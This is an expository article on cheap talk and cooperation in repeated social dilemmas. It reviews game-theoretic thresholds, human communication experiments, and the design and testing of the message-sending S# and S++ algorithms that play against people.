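# Cheap talk and persuasion in repeated social dilemmas between people and AI agents

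## Repeated social dilemmas and what a free message can change

A social dilemma is a situation in which each player gains by not cooperating, but all do better if all cooperate. Examples include two firms that could both hold back output to keep prices high, and two colleagues who share the credit for a project but would each rather leave the work to the other. When the same two players face the dilemma over many rounds and can react to earlier ones, they play a repeated game. Since the 2010s, researchers have had people play such games with a computer program that can send them messages. The early programs chose phrases from a prepared list, while newer ones use a language model and hold a conversation. In both cases the messages are free to send and not binding, but they may still change what the person does next, which can benefit both players or harm the person.

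### The dilemma in a single round

The best-known social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. Oudah, Rahwan and colleagues (2018), in *How AI Wins Friends and Influences People in Repeated Games*, ran one of the main experiments on people and talking algorithms, and set the points for each round like this:

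| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | player 60, partner 60 | player 0, partner 100 |
| **Player defects** | player 100, partner 0 | player 20, partner 20 |

Defecting earns 100 instead of 60 if the partner cooperates, and 20 instead of nothing if the partner defects. Defection is therefore better either way, but two players who both defect get 20 each when they could have had 60. Beliefs about the partner don't change the best choice. If a player thinks the partner will cooperate with probability p, the expected payoff is 60p from cooperating and 20 + 80p from defecting, which is larger for every p from 0 to 1. Taking turns exploiting each other would average only 50 each, less than the 60 from mutual cooperation.

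Oudah and colleagues also used Chicken, in which each player either yields or stands firm. If both yield, each gets 84. If only one yields, that player gets 33 and the other gets 100. If both stand firm, neither gets anything. The best reply to a firm partner is to yield, so a threat to stand firm benefits the player who makes it if the partner believes it.

### When a shared future makes cooperation pay

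Suppose now that after each round, another follows with a fixed probability δ, called the continuation probability. At δ = 0.8, a game lasts five rounds on average, though any round may be the last.

A future gives players something to threaten each other with. The harshest threat is a rule called grim trigger: cooperate until someone defects, then defect in every round that remains. Against a partner who uses it, a player who keeps cooperating expects

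60 + 60δ + 60δ² + … = 60/(1 − δ).

A player who defects at once takes 100 in the first round and 20 in every later one:

100 + 20δ + 20δ² + … = 100 + 20δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when 60 ≥ 100(1 − δ) + 20δ, which gives

δ ≥ (100 − 60)/(100 − 20) = 0.5.

The answer is one half because a player who betrays gains 40 points once, then loses 40 points in every later round by getting 20 instead of 60. Betrayal therefore brings no net gain once the player expects at least one more round, and at δ = 0.5 the expected number of further rounds is exactly one.

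Tit-for-tat is a milder rule under which a player cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move. The milder punishment makes betrayal harder to deter. Someone who betrays a tit-for-tat player once and then goes back to cooperating gains 40 now and loses 60 in the next round, when the partner retaliates. To deter this, 60δ must be at least 40, so δ must be at least two thirds.

All this depends on the players not knowing when the game will end. If both know which round is last, the single-round reasoning applies there and both defect. Cooperating in the round before then can't affect what happens next, so both defect there too, and so on back to the first round. Oudah and colleagues therefore had people play 50 rounds without telling them how many there would be.

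People cooperate more when the game is more likely to continue, as the calculation predicts, but it is a poor guide to what any one person will do. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) told participants that their partner was a computer playing grim trigger, and chose payoffs that again put the threshold at 0.5. Among their students, first-round cooperation rose from 10% at a continuation probability of 0.1 to 76% at 0.7. But across three groups of participants, only 1 to 3% followed the calculation exactly in every game, and between 40 and 54% went back to cooperating at least once after they had set off the permanent punishment, when cooperating could no longer earn them anything.

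### Why the outcome depends on beliefs

A continuation probability above one half makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If both players defect in every round, neither can gain by being the only one to change, so constant defection is also an equilibrium. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) report an experiment in which people chat with a language model before they choose. They point out that which equilibrium the players reach depends on what each expects of the other, and that communication can shape that expectation.

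A simplified choice shows how much expectations matter. Suppose a player must pick one of two rules for the whole game, grim trigger ("cooperate until betrayed") or always defect, and believes that the partner has picked one of the same two. At δ = 0.8 the player's expected totals are these:

| | Partner uses grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player uses grim trigger** | 300 | 80 |
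| **Player always defects** | 180 | 100 |

Grim trigger earns 120 more than always defecting does against a cooperative partner. Against a constant defector it earns 20 less, because the player cooperates in the first round, before the punishment begins. If p is the probability that the partner is cooperative, grim trigger is the better choice when 120p > 20(1 − p), or p > 1/7. A player who thinks the partner is five times as likely to be a defector as a cooperator should therefore still start by cooperating.

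At δ = 0.6 the possible gain has shrunk to 20 while the possible loss is still 20, so the player needs to think the partner is more likely than not to cooperate. For these payoffs the threshold probability is (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1). It reaches 1 at δ = 0.5, where only a player who is certain that the partner will cooperate would do the same. Below δ = 0.5, as in the single round, no belief about the partner is enough to justify cooperating.

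Andres (2024) gives the general derivation in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication* and also works out how long a future is needed for a given belief. With the payoffs used here, a player who thinks the two rules equally likely needs a continuation probability of 0.6. If something raises that belief to 0.9, about 0.51 is enough.

Laboratory data on people playing people, mostly without any chance to talk, fit this picture fairly well. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled the choices of 2,415 participants from 15 papers. By their seventh repeated game, 49% of participants opened with cooperation where it could be an equilibrium, against 14% where it could not. However, people cooperated about as rarely as in single-round games when cooperation was an equilibrium but a player who thought the partner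 equally likely to cooperate or defect would do better to defect. In the running example, this is the band from 0.5 to 0.6, where the future is long enough for cooperation and only confidence in the partner is missing.

The two-rule model probably understates the difficulty in longer games, though. With a continuation probability of 0.98, which gives 50 rounds on average, the required belief drops to about 1%, so fear of meeting a constant defector could hardly keep anyone from cooperating. Real players have many more rules to choose from, and they may fail to work out which one their partner is using or disagree about what is fair. One of the other games that Oudah and colleagues used rewards a pair for taking turns, but the players have to agree on the turns and on who goes first. A message can help them do that even when neither doubts the other's goodwill.

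### What cheap talk can do in theory

Cheap talk is communication that has no direct effect on payoffs, binds no one and cannot be verified when it is sent. In each round of the games that Oudah and colleagues ran, each player sent a message before seeing the other's, and then both chose their actions. Oudah and colleagues distinguish a player's behavioural strategy for choosing actions from their signalling strategy for choosing messages, and the two need not match.

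Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that free messages can be informative. Talk has no direct effect on payoffs, but the listener's response does, and a speaker who shares some of the listener's interests has a reason not to mislead. Their example is a job applicant who knows her own ability. If she would be miserable in a post that did not suit her, she can tell the employer the truth and the employer can believe her. But if she wants the better-paid post whatever her ability, her claim carries no information.

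In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analyze the case between these extremes, in which the speaker wants to exaggerate a little. Precise claims are then not credible, because the listener would discount them and the speaker would inflate them further. But the speaker can credibly make a vague claim, reporting only which of several ranges the truth falls in, if the ranges are wide enough that claiming the next one up would exaggerate more than the speaker wants. Under their assumptions, the closer the two parties' interests are, the more the listener can learn.

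Players in a social dilemma mostly talk about what they intend to do, and Farrell and Rabin offer two tests for such messages. A message is self-committing if the speaker has an incentive to carry it out once the listener believes it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true but not when it is false. "I will cooperate" fails both tests in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, because the speaker gains by defecting whether or not the partner believes the message, and wants the partner to cooperate whatever the speaker plans to do.

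With repetition at δ = 0.8, the proposal "let us both cooperate, and if either of us defects, that is the end of it" becomes self-committing. If the partner accepts and means it, the speaker earns 300 by keeping to the deal and 180 by breaking it at once. The proposal is still not self-signalling, because a speaker who plans to defect throughout also wants the partner to accept. That speaker earns 180 instead of 100 if the partner accepts, and can therefore send the same message.

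Theorists disagree about how much this failure matters. Farrell and Rabin report the game theorist Robert Aumann's view that a message which is self-committing but not self-signalling should not be believed. They see the force of this view but still expect such messages to help, and point out that antitrust law forbids competitors to discuss prices, which would be odd if talk had no effect. Experiments in which people talk to each other largely support them. In Andres's laboratory games, however, the payoff to a lone cooperator still affected how often people cooperated when they could talk beforehand. Someone certain that their partner would cooperate would have ignored that payoff, so talk seems to reduce doubt without removing it.

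Even honest talk has limits when players want different agreements. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, studied firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. He found that talk helps them coordinate some of the time, but never fully if their interests conflict even slightly. A single round of Chicken involves the same kind of conflict, because it has two stable outcomes and each player prefers a different one.

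There is also always an equilibrium, which theorists call babbling, in which the listener ignores every message and the speaker therefore has no reason to send informative ones. Farrell and Rabin think this is absurd between people who share a language and have no reason to lie to each other. It is a more serious possibility when the speaker is a machine. According to Anwar and Georgalos, talk with a program works as it does between people only if the program's stated intentions are informative about what it then does and the person finds them credible.

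### Plan messages and social messages

The theory covers only talk about play, but the programs in the experiments also send other kinds of messages. In the lists that Oudah and colleagues wrote for their algorithms, some phrases propose a course of action ("Let's always play…", "This round, let's play…"), accept the partner's proposal or announce a punishment. These are plan messages, which include proposals, acceptances, promises and threats. Other phrases are social messages, which carry no plan. They include greetings, thanks for cooperating, apologies for a punishment already given and insults such as "selfish traitor". Anwar and Georgalos sort their participants' chat in much the same way, separating rules of play, promises and threats from social and emotional content.

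Many actual messages do two things at once. One of the more polite phrases compliments the partner on their generosity and accepts their proposal. Another announces a penalty for the next round and offers to cooperate again afterward. When cooperation follows such a message, it is hard to tell which part caused it.

In a plan message, the speaker claims to follow a particular rule, which can push p over the threshold in the belief calculation above. A compliment makes no such claim, but it could still raise p if people assume that a friendly partner will cooperate. It could also change what people want. Farrell and Rabin note that for moderate stakes people often behave as if mutual cooperation were worth more to them than the money it pays, so they prefer to cooperate as long as the other does. Kind words might strengthen that preference. To test whether cooperation comes from friendly talk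 itself or from the plans it carries, Oudah and colleagues ran a second experiment with a program that kept its courteous phrases but could neither propose plans nor understand its partner's.

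## How talk changes cooperation between people

The effect of people's own messages on cooperation is the baseline for judging a program's messages. Researchers have studied this effect since the late 1950s by letting some players talk before or during a social dilemma while others play in silence. They agree that talk usually increases cooperation but disagree about why. The reason matters because a machine may be able to do only part of what a human speaker does.

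### The size of the effect

Balliet (2010) pooled 45 effect sizes in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*. On average, talk raised cooperation by about one standard deviation (d = 1.01). If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person who could talk cooperated more than about 84% of those who could not.

That average probably overstates the effect to expect from a program that sends text to one person. Face-to-face discussion had an effect size of 1.21, compared with only 0.46 for written messages. An effect of 0.46 means that the average person who wrote messages cooperated more than about 68% of those who didn't communicate. Talk also helped more in larger groups, and two players are the smallest possible group. There was no statistically detectable difference between talking before a repeated dilemma and talking during it.

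Written messages can raise cooperation more than the figure of 0.46 suggests. Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017), in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, describe an experiment by Bochet and colleagues (2006) with a ten-round public goods game, in which group members each decide how much to pay into a common fund. Talking in a chat room raised contributions almost as much as talking face to face, but exchanging only numbers by computer had no effect. Written messages may therefore be less effective partly because experimenters let people write so little.

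*Institutions and cooperation* (Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, 2024), a later meta-analysis, examines more broadly how the structural features of a social dilemma affect cooperation. Balliet's earlier estimates concern talk alone, but they average over many kinds of game, so we can learn little from them about how talk affects cooperation between two people who meet repeatedly.

### Talking once and talking in every round

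Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, studied that case. Each participant played seven repeated games, each with a different person. After each round, the game had a 0.8 probability of continuing. Some pairs could not talk, some could chat on screen only before the first round, and others could chat before every round.

A player's income in each round depended on their own choice and a signal of their partner's choice. The signal was wrong 10% of the time. On average, each player earned 27 points if both cooperated and 19 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 35 and the cooperator earned 3. With these payoffs, the belief threshold for cooperating is 40%, compared with about 14% in the earlier example.

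Dvorak and Fehrler also varied what players could find out about each other's choices. In one version, both players learned what the other had chosen. In a second, both saw the same error-prone signals of those choices. In a third, each saw only the signal of their partner's choice.

Anwar and Georgalos, who later borrowed the design, report that talk before the first round raised cooperation by 53 percentage points when players could see their partner's real choices. Talk before every round added a modest further gain. Dvorak and Fehrler found that when players saw only error-prone signals of those choices, talk before the first round still produced very high cooperation at the start, but players had to keep talking to maintain it. Continued talk seems to matter mainly when players can't tell what their partner did, which may explain why Balliet found no effect of timing.

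Talk also changed how people reacted to an apparent betrayal. Dvorak and Fehrler estimated which of 24 rules best fitted each group's choices in the last three games. Without talk, between 42% and 61% of participants always defected. With talk, at most 2% did. Many moved to rules that are lenient, meaning that they let an isolated defection pass, or forgiving, meaning that they return to cooperation after punishing. The estimated share of participants using such rules rose as follows:

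| What players could see | No talk | Talk before the first round | Talk before every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's real choice | 46% | 77% | 100% |
| The same error-prone signals | 34% | 79% | 94% |
| Only the signal about the partner | 45% | 87% | 97% |

The estimates for single rules are very imprecise, but the rise in the combined share is large in all three versions.

### Agreeing on a plan

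Players who can see their partner's real choices don't need talk to clear up doubts about the past, but they still don't know what the partner will do next, and their chats mostly dealt with that. Dvorak and Fehrler had two raters code the chats and counted a message type only where both raters found it. Among pairs who could see real choices and talked only before play, 54% of the coded passages proposed mutual cooperation and 69% accepted a proposal.

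Only about 1% of these passages contained a threat of punishment, open or implied, even though such a threat is what gives a selfish player a reason to keep the agreement. Players may have assumed, without saying so, that betrayal would end the deal. The raters often disagreed about what counted as a threat, so the true share could be somewhat higher, but threats are very unlikely to have been common.

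Small talk also appeared in 82% of those passages, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the plan.

The Stag Hunt gives cleaner evidence that talk can increase cooperation solely by changing what players expect of each other. Two players do best by hunting a stag together, but a player who hunts it alone does worse than one who plays safe. Neither player gains by exploiting a partner who hunts the stag, so the only obstacle is doubt about what the partner will do. *Communication increases cooperation among students in a coordination game* (2025) reports that pairs increasingly chose to hunt the stag together over repeated trials, but only when they could communicate.

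Talking may also help people judge how cooperative their partner is, apart from any plan the partner states. He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015), in *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, found that face-to-face talk raised cooperation by 56 percentage points. They attribute roughly 74% of the gain, or about 41 points, to type recognition, in which participants judged how cooperative the other person was and adjusted their own choice accordingly. Type recognition also works through beliefs, but those beliefs rest on an impression of the speaker. Text gives people less to judge by, which would help explain the gap between speech and writing in Balliet's data.

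### Keeping a promise

Beliefs about the partner can't fully explain why talk increases cooperation. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, no such belief gives a selfish player a reason to cooperate, yet *Covenants without Swords* (Bicchieri, 2002) points out that talk dramatically increases cooperation in one-shot dilemmas too. Bicchieri argues that talk does this by bringing social norms into play, such as the norm of keeping one's word, rather than by making people feel that they belong to a group.

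In *Communication, Commitment, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Kerr and Kaufman-Gilliland (1994) tested whether people cooperate after group discussion because they care about the group or because they gave their word. They varied how much a person's cooperation helped the group. People who cooperate out of concern for the group should do so less when it helps little, while those keeping a promise have the same reason as before. Discussion increased cooperation even when cooperating did the group little good, which favors the promise as the explanation.

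*Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) examines what makes people keep a promise. In its game, one player decides whether to enter a partnership, and the other then decides in private whether to make a costly effort that benefits the first player. When the second player could send a written message beforehand, many promised to make the effort. More first players then entered the partnership, and more second players made the effort. Charness and Dufwenberg's explanation is that people who make a promise believe the listener is counting on it and would feel guilty about letting them down.

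The same researchers later ran a small experiment in which one player decided whether to hire another without knowing the other's ability. As Arechar and colleagues recount, low-ability workers had an option that was better for both sides, and letting them send messages raised the share who chose it from 40% to 78%. Of the 28 low-ability workers who could send messages, 15 admitted their low ability and said they would treat the employer well, and all 15 did. Six falsely claimed high ability, and seven kept silent.

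It is less clear how much promises add when the players will also meet again. Type recognition accounts for all but about 15 of the 56 points in He and colleagues' study, and those 15 are shared between promises and reduced social distance. In Dvorak and Fehrler's chats before play, explicit promises appeared in only 4 to 8% of passages. But players very often said "yes" to proposals of mutual cooperation, which is arguably also a promise, so counting only explicit promises probably understates how often people feel bound.

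### Repairing cooperation after a bad signal

After two players have cooperated for several rounds, one may see a signal that the other defected. The signal may be false, and retaliation could start a real conflict. Dvorak and Fehrler recorded what players wrote at this point if they had always cooperated and had seen no earlier sign of defection.

The players mostly exchanged information. When each player saw only the signal about the partner, 64% of the passages reported the bad signal, often by mentioning that the writer had earned nothing in the round. Another 14% accused the partner of cheating. When both players saw the same signals, accusations fell to 5% and 13% of passages expressed empathy. Players didn't apologize in either version.

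A player suspected of defecting after a bad signal can claim to have cooperated, and a guilty player can make the same claim just as easily. The claim was still informative. After a bad signal, players who had cooperated said so about 30% of the time, while players who had defected falsely claimed to have cooperated 8% of the time when signals were private and 3% when both players saw them. Among players who made the claim, 61% were telling the truth with private signals and 83% with shared ones. Together, these rates imply that roughly three in ten bad signals were false alarms, so players who claimed to have cooperated were at least twice as likely to be innocent as players with a bad signal overall.

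Reports of this kind were associated with more cooperation. Dvorak and Fehrler estimate that, with private signals, the chance of mutual cooperation after a bad signal was about 32% if neither player commented on it, 66% if the player who saw it reported it, and 84% if the suspected player claimed to have cooperated. The last estimate is imprecise, and players who sent these messages may have been more willing to cooperate in the first place, so the messages may explain only part of the difference.

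### When talk does not help

Arechar and colleagues tested a much narrower form of talk. Their 312 participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a continuation probability of 7/8. In each round, the computer had a one-in-eight chance of replacing a player's intended action with the opposite one. Players saw their partner's actual action but not the intended one. In half the sessions, they also had to send one of two messages, "I chose A" or "I chose B", where A meant cooperation. The partner saw the message together with the action, after both players had chosen.

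The experiment also varied what cooperation was worth. Cooperating cost a player something and gave the partner either twice that amount or one and a half times as much. The share of players who intended to cooperate was as follows:

| | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Higher return, first round | 47% | 60% |
| Higher return, all rounds | 33% | 44% |
| Lower return, first round | 39% | 28% |
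| Lower return, all rounds | 25% | 21% |

The gains in the higher-return game are statistically significant, but the evidence for harm in the lower-return game is weaker. If messages had no effect, a first-round difference at least as large as the one observed would occur about 6% of the time, and the difference over all rounds could easily be due to chance.

Most messages were honest: 78% matched the intended action in the higher-return game and 68% in the lower-return game. But 92% of participants in the higher-return game and 98% in the lower-return game lied at least once, nearly always by defecting and claiming to have cooperated. Players who defected admitted it about 60% of the time in both games, so messages were more honest in the higher-return game only because more players cooperated and had no defection to hide. Lies were most common the first time players defected in a game,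 when lying could do the most damage. Fewer than half admitted that first defection.

Much of this fits the belief account of cheap talk. In the higher-return game, cooperation can be an equilibrium but is too risky for players who are unsure of their partner, and talk can reassure them. In the lower-return game, errors are so frequent relative to the gains that grim trigger can't sustain cooperation. Messages would reveal intentions and make cooperation sustainable there too if everyone told the truth, but a defector gains by claiming to have cooperated. Players were right to put little trust in this claim. When a partner's action came out as defection but the message claimed cooperation, the defection was a real accident in only 8% of cases in the lower-return game, against 24% in the higher-return game. Players responded by cooperating and saying so 14% of the time in the lower-return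 game and 33% in the higher-return one.

They were also less forgiving when a partner repeated the excuse. In the higher-return game, they forgave a defection accompanied by a cooperative message 52% of the time if the partner had cooperated and said so in the previous round, but only 16% of the time if the partner had used the same excuse for defecting in that round. They forgave an openly admitted defection after a cooperative round 29% of the time, so the excuse did help when the partner hadn't just used it.

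Other results fit the account less well. Being able to send messages changed cooperation even in the first round, before players had received any message that could have raised their confidence in their current partner. Players may have expected that they could explain accidents later, or that people in general would behave better when they could talk.

The account also does not predict that talk would reduce cooperation in the lower-return game, because players who don't believe messages should ignore them and behave as they would in silence. Arechar and colleagues suggest that the messages may have made players more suspicious of one another, but they did not test this. They also cite an experiment by Andersson and Wengström (2007) on repeated price competition, in which free messages could harm cooperation while messages that cost something to send improved it.

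Participants also lied less than we would expect of selfish players. In the lower-return game, those whose play best matched always defecting while claiming to cooperate earned 0.39 units per round, while those who defected and admitted it earned 0.26. Yet an estimated 41% of participants were honest defectors, about twice the share who were liars. Some may not have noticed that lying paid better, but Arechar and colleagues also suggest that people find lying unpleasant. If so, free messages between people are more credible than the payoffs alone imply, because many speakers would give up money to avoid lying.

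## S#, a learning algorithm that talks: how it works and how people responded

A program lacks people's reluctance to lie, so its designers need another way to connect what it announces with what it does. In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) generated a program's messages directly from the strategy it was following. Their program, S# (pronounced "S sharp"), adds speech to S++, a learning algorithm that Crandall published in 2014. When the players can't exchange messages, S# and S++ are identical.

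A program that plays with people has only a few dozen rounds to learn, and most learning algorithms need far more. In *Learning in Repeated Games*, Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues (2014) had eight algorithms each play the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, with the running example's payoffs divided by 100. On the running example's scale, five of the algorithms stayed at about 40 to 45 points a round for well over 100 rounds, while random choices earn 45 on average. Two others settled into mutual defection within 100 rounds, and only S++ reached mutual cooperation in that time.

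S++ uses the payoffs to work out a set of complete strategies before the game begins. Crandall and colleagues call these strategies experts. During the game, S++ mainly has to learn which expert to use, which gives it a head start over an algorithm that builds up its strategy move by move.

### From payoffs to strategies

To find its experts, S++ first looks for plans that the two players could agree on. It combines their payoffs into one score, ω × (own payoff) + (1 − ω) × (partner's payoff), and finds the joint plan with the highest score for several values of ω between 0 and 1. In the running example, mutual cooperation always scores 60, and exploiting the partner scores 100ω. Exploitation therefore wins when ω is above 0.6, being exploited wins when ω is below 0.4, and mutual cooperation wins in between. S++ then adds plans that alternate between two of these outcomes from one round to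 the next. That gives six plans:

| Plan | Program's average | Partner's average |
|---|---|---|
| Program always exploits partner | 100 | 0 |
| Alternate between that and mutual cooperation | 80 | 30 |
| Both always cooperate | 60 | 60 |
| Take turns exploiting each other | 50 | 50 |
| Alternate between mutual cooperation and partner exploiting program | 30 | 80 |
| Partner always exploits program | 0 | 100 |

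S++ keeps five plans. One is the plan closest to an equal split. Two others are the best plan for each player that still gives the other at least what they could guarantee themselves, which is 20 in this game. The program's best such plan gives it 80 and its partner 30. The partner is exploited every other round under this plan, but would still gain by agreeing if they could expect nothing better than mutual defection. S++ chooses the remaining two plans so that the payoffs of all five differ as much as possible.

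Each plan yields two experts. One keeps to its side of the plan whatever the partner does. The other is a trigger strategy, which punishes a partner who departs from the plan until the partner has lost more than they gained by departing. Suppose the plan is mutual cooperation and the partner defects once, earning 100 points instead of 60. If both players defect in the next round, the partner has 120 points from two rounds, the same as from cooperating. The punishment therefore lasts another round, which leaves the partner with 140 points instead of 180, and then the program offers to cooperate again. Like grim trigger, this rule leaves a player who betrays worse off in a long game, but it lets cooperation resume after a betrayal.

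Three more experts bring the total to 13. One secures the highest payoff a player can guarantee, and another is a strategy Crandall and colleagues call preventative. The last is a simple learning algorithm, MBRL-1, which estimates how the partner behaves and plays the best reply. It quickly learns to defect in every round against a partner who always cooperates.

### Lowering the aspiration until a plan works

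S++ chooses among its experts using an aspiration level, the average payoff per round that it treats as achievable. The idea is older than S++. *Aspiration Learning in Coordination Games* (2011) describes a player who repeats an action as long as the rewards exceed the aspiration level and otherwise drops it, so the player looks for a good enough action instead of the best one. S++ applies this idea to whole strategies. Researchers still use aspiration learning to help players coordinate, for instance in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025).

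The algorithm repeats the following cycle throughout the game:

1. It estimates each expert's potential, the highest average payoff the expert could bring if the partner went along with it.
2. It keeps the experts whose potential is at least as high as the aspiration level. In symbols, E(t) = {e_j ∈ E : ρ_j(t) ≥ α(t)}, where E is the full set of experts, ρ_j is the potential of expert e_j and α is the aspiration level.
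3. If the partner has proposed a plan, S# narrows the choice to experts that fit the proposal. If none of the remaining experts fits, S# ignores the proposal. S++ skips this step.
4. It selects one of the remaining experts, and tends to stay with an expert whose payoffs have met the aspiration level.
5. It follows the selected expert for m rounds.
6. It updates the aspiration level by the rule α ← λ^m·α + (1 − λ^m)·R, where R is the average payoff over those m rounds and λ is a number between 0 and 1. The closer λ is to 1, the more slowly the aspiration level changes.

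Suppose that λ^m is 0.9, the aspiration level starts at 60, and S# earns only 20 a round because its partner keeps defecting. The new level is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 20 = 56, and the next two updates lower it to 52.4 and 49.2. The plan of taking turns exploiting each other is worth 50, so it becomes eligible only after the third update. If the partner had proposed that plan from the start, S# would have ignored the proposal until then.

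A higher starting level explains why S++ often begins by trying to bully its partner. If the level starts at 80 and the program again earns 20 a round, the first four updates lower it to 74, 68.6, 63.7 and 59.4. Mutual cooperation, worth 60, becomes eligible only after the fourth update. Until then, the only eligible plans in the table are those in which the program exploits its partner.

The same rule helps keep cooperation going once it has begun. If the aspiration level is below 60 when the pair starts to cooperate, it climbs toward 60 without passing it. The payoff therefore continues to meet the aspiration level, and the algorithm does not change its strategy. In mutual defection, the level sinks toward 20 but stays slightly above it, so the algorithm keeps trying other strategies.

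### Tests against other algorithms

Crandall and colleagues compared S++ with 24 other algorithms by having them play one another in simulations. They used all 144 types of two-player game in which each player has two actions and ranks the four outcomes without ties. The games lasted 100, 1,000 or 50,000 rounds. They judged each algorithm on six measures, including its average payoff, its worst result against any partner and how well it survived when more successful algorithms spread through the population.

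S++ ranked first or second on every measure at every game length, with an average rank of 1.2. No other algorithm was as consistent. A generous version of tit-for-tat, which does well in the prisoner's dilemma, had an average rank of 15.3 across all the games. Algorithms that minimize regret, the method behind champion poker programs, had average ranks between 17 and 20.

Some entries in the comparison combined the same experts with a different rule for choosing among them, or the same rule with simpler experts. Their average ranks give an idea of which part matters more:

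| Rule for choosing an expert | Full set of experts | Simpler experts |
|---|---|---|
| S++ (filter by aspiration level) | 1.2 | 6.1 |
| EEE (mostly use what has paid best, sometimes explore) | 9.1 | 15.7 |
| Exp3 (minimize regret) | 17.2 | 20.9 |

Replacing the S++ rule lowers the algorithm's rank by about 8 to 16 places, and simplifying the experts lowers it by about 4 to 7. The exact ranks depend on which algorithms Crandall and colleagues included, and Crandall designed S++, the winner. But S++ leads by a wide margin on very different measures, so its lead probably doesn't depend on a few favorable opponents.

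S++ gets some of its high payoffs by exploiting its partners. In simulations of Chicken, it first tried to bully a copy of itself and turned to fair plans only when that failed. Against an algorithm that also bullied, S++ learned to yield. Against MBRL-2, another learning algorithm, it quickly learned to stand firm until MBRL-2 gave in and left it the higher payoff. An older algorithm without the aspiration filter did not learn to bully MBRL-2 consistently. The aspiration filter, which makes S++ hold out for mutual cooperation against a defector, can therefore also make it hold out for a partner's submission.

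### Playing with people in silence

The first test with people used no messages. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues recruited 58 people on a university campus, nearly all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers. Each played four different games of at least 50 rounds, with a different partner in each: S++, a person, a more traditional learning algorithm and a program similar to tit-for-tat. The participants did not know which partner they had, and they earned between $5 and $15 depending on their payoffs.

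S++ earned about as much with people as people earned with each other, while the traditional algorithm earned less. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues took this as evidence that such algorithms were catching up with people in social games. Crandall and colleagues later reported that, in what appears to be the same experiment, S++ and its human partners reached mutual cooperation in fewer than 30% of rounds, even though S++ reliably cooperated with copies of itself. The two accounts are compatible because people often failed to cooperate with each other too, so an algorithm could earn as much as they did without being a good partner.

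In these studies, mutual cooperation means the outcome that maximizes the product of the two players' gains over the payoffs they could each guarantee themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma of the running example, that outcome is 60 each, which gives a product of (60 − 20) × (60 − 20) = 1,600. Taking turns exploiting each other gives only 30 × 30 = 900. In some other games, taking turns is the best outcome under this definition.

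### Turning a strategy into speech

Many learning algorithms store what they have learned as numbers that mean nothing to a human partner. The experts in S++ are easier to put into words, because each stands for a recognizable policy such as "cooperate, and punish anyone who doesn't". S# gives each expert a state machine, a set of rules that specify, after each event, which phrase to send and which situation the game is now in.

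Oudah, Babushkin and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Interact with a Human Partner*, give the complete rules for an early version. For a trigger strategy that offers mutual cooperation, the main ones work like this:

| Event inside the program | What the program tells the partner |
|---|---|
| The algorithm selects this expert | A proposal to cooperate, with a threat to punish any refusal |
| The round's payoff meets the aspiration level | Approval, such as "Excellent!" |
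| The partner has gained by departing from the plan | An insult such as "You fool!", the action it expected, and a threat |
| The partner loses points during the punishment | A taunt, such as "Take that!" |
| The punishment has canceled the partner's gain | Forgiveness and a reminder that cooperation pays both players more |

The designers wrote all the phrases, so the insults express no anger and the program did not learn that insults work. A matching expert that follows the same plan without punishing proposes cooperation without a threat and answers a betrayal with milder reproaches such as "That was not fair!" A partner could therefore learn something about the program's strategy from the tone of its messages alone.

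The same expert selects both the action and the message, so a proposal normally describes what the program is about to do. The signalling strategy therefore follows from the behavioural strategy. This makes the program's stated intentions informative, as Anwar and Georgalos require, though people may still not find them credible.

This kind of honesty has two limits. First, the program reports its current plan but does not commit to keeping it. After m rounds it may select a different expert and drop a plan it has announced. The early version signaled such a switch with phrases like "I've changed my mind", and if the switch canceled a threatened punishment, it told the partner it would let them off this time. Second, an honest proposal may be unfair, as when the program announces that it will take the higher payoff and then does so.

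Linking speech to strategy also lets S# use the same phrases in many games. The rules refer to general ideas, such as whether the partner kept to the plan or whether a punishment is over, rather than particular moves. In simple games, S# proposes exact actions for both players. When each round involves a series of moves, it makes broader proposals such as "Let's cooperate", and the partner has to infer the details.

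Honest messages make S# easier to exploit. A partner could keep proposing mutual cooperation and then defect once S# cooperates. S# therefore gives a partner's proposals less weight the more often that partner has failed to follow through on them. It also stops talking when the partner repeatedly ignores its proposals, partly because people use silence to show displeasure.

### A robot that spoke but did not listen

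Oudah and colleagues tested the early version in 2015 with 96 people from the Masdar Institute, a research university in Abu Dhabi. They used two games with several moves per round. In one, the maze game, two players cross a grid through gates. If both take the cooperative route, they earn 16 points each. A player who takes the shortcut while the other cooperates earns 22 and leaves the other with nothing. If both try the shortcut, they earn 7 each. Deterring betrayal requires a shorter future than in the running example, because the threshold is (22 − 16)/(22 − 7) = 0.4.

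In the Block Game, two players take turns picking from nine blocks until each has three. A set scores the total value of its blocks if they share a color, share a shape or have nothing in common. Any other set loses points. A player who takes all the squares gets 40 points, but the other player can get only 10, by taking the triangles. Players who alternate who gets the squares from round to round average 25 each. A safer arrangement, in which both collect blocks with nothing in common, gives each player 18 points every round and does not depend on the partner returning a favor. Without words, neither player can easily propose alternating, since giving up the squares once may look like weakness.

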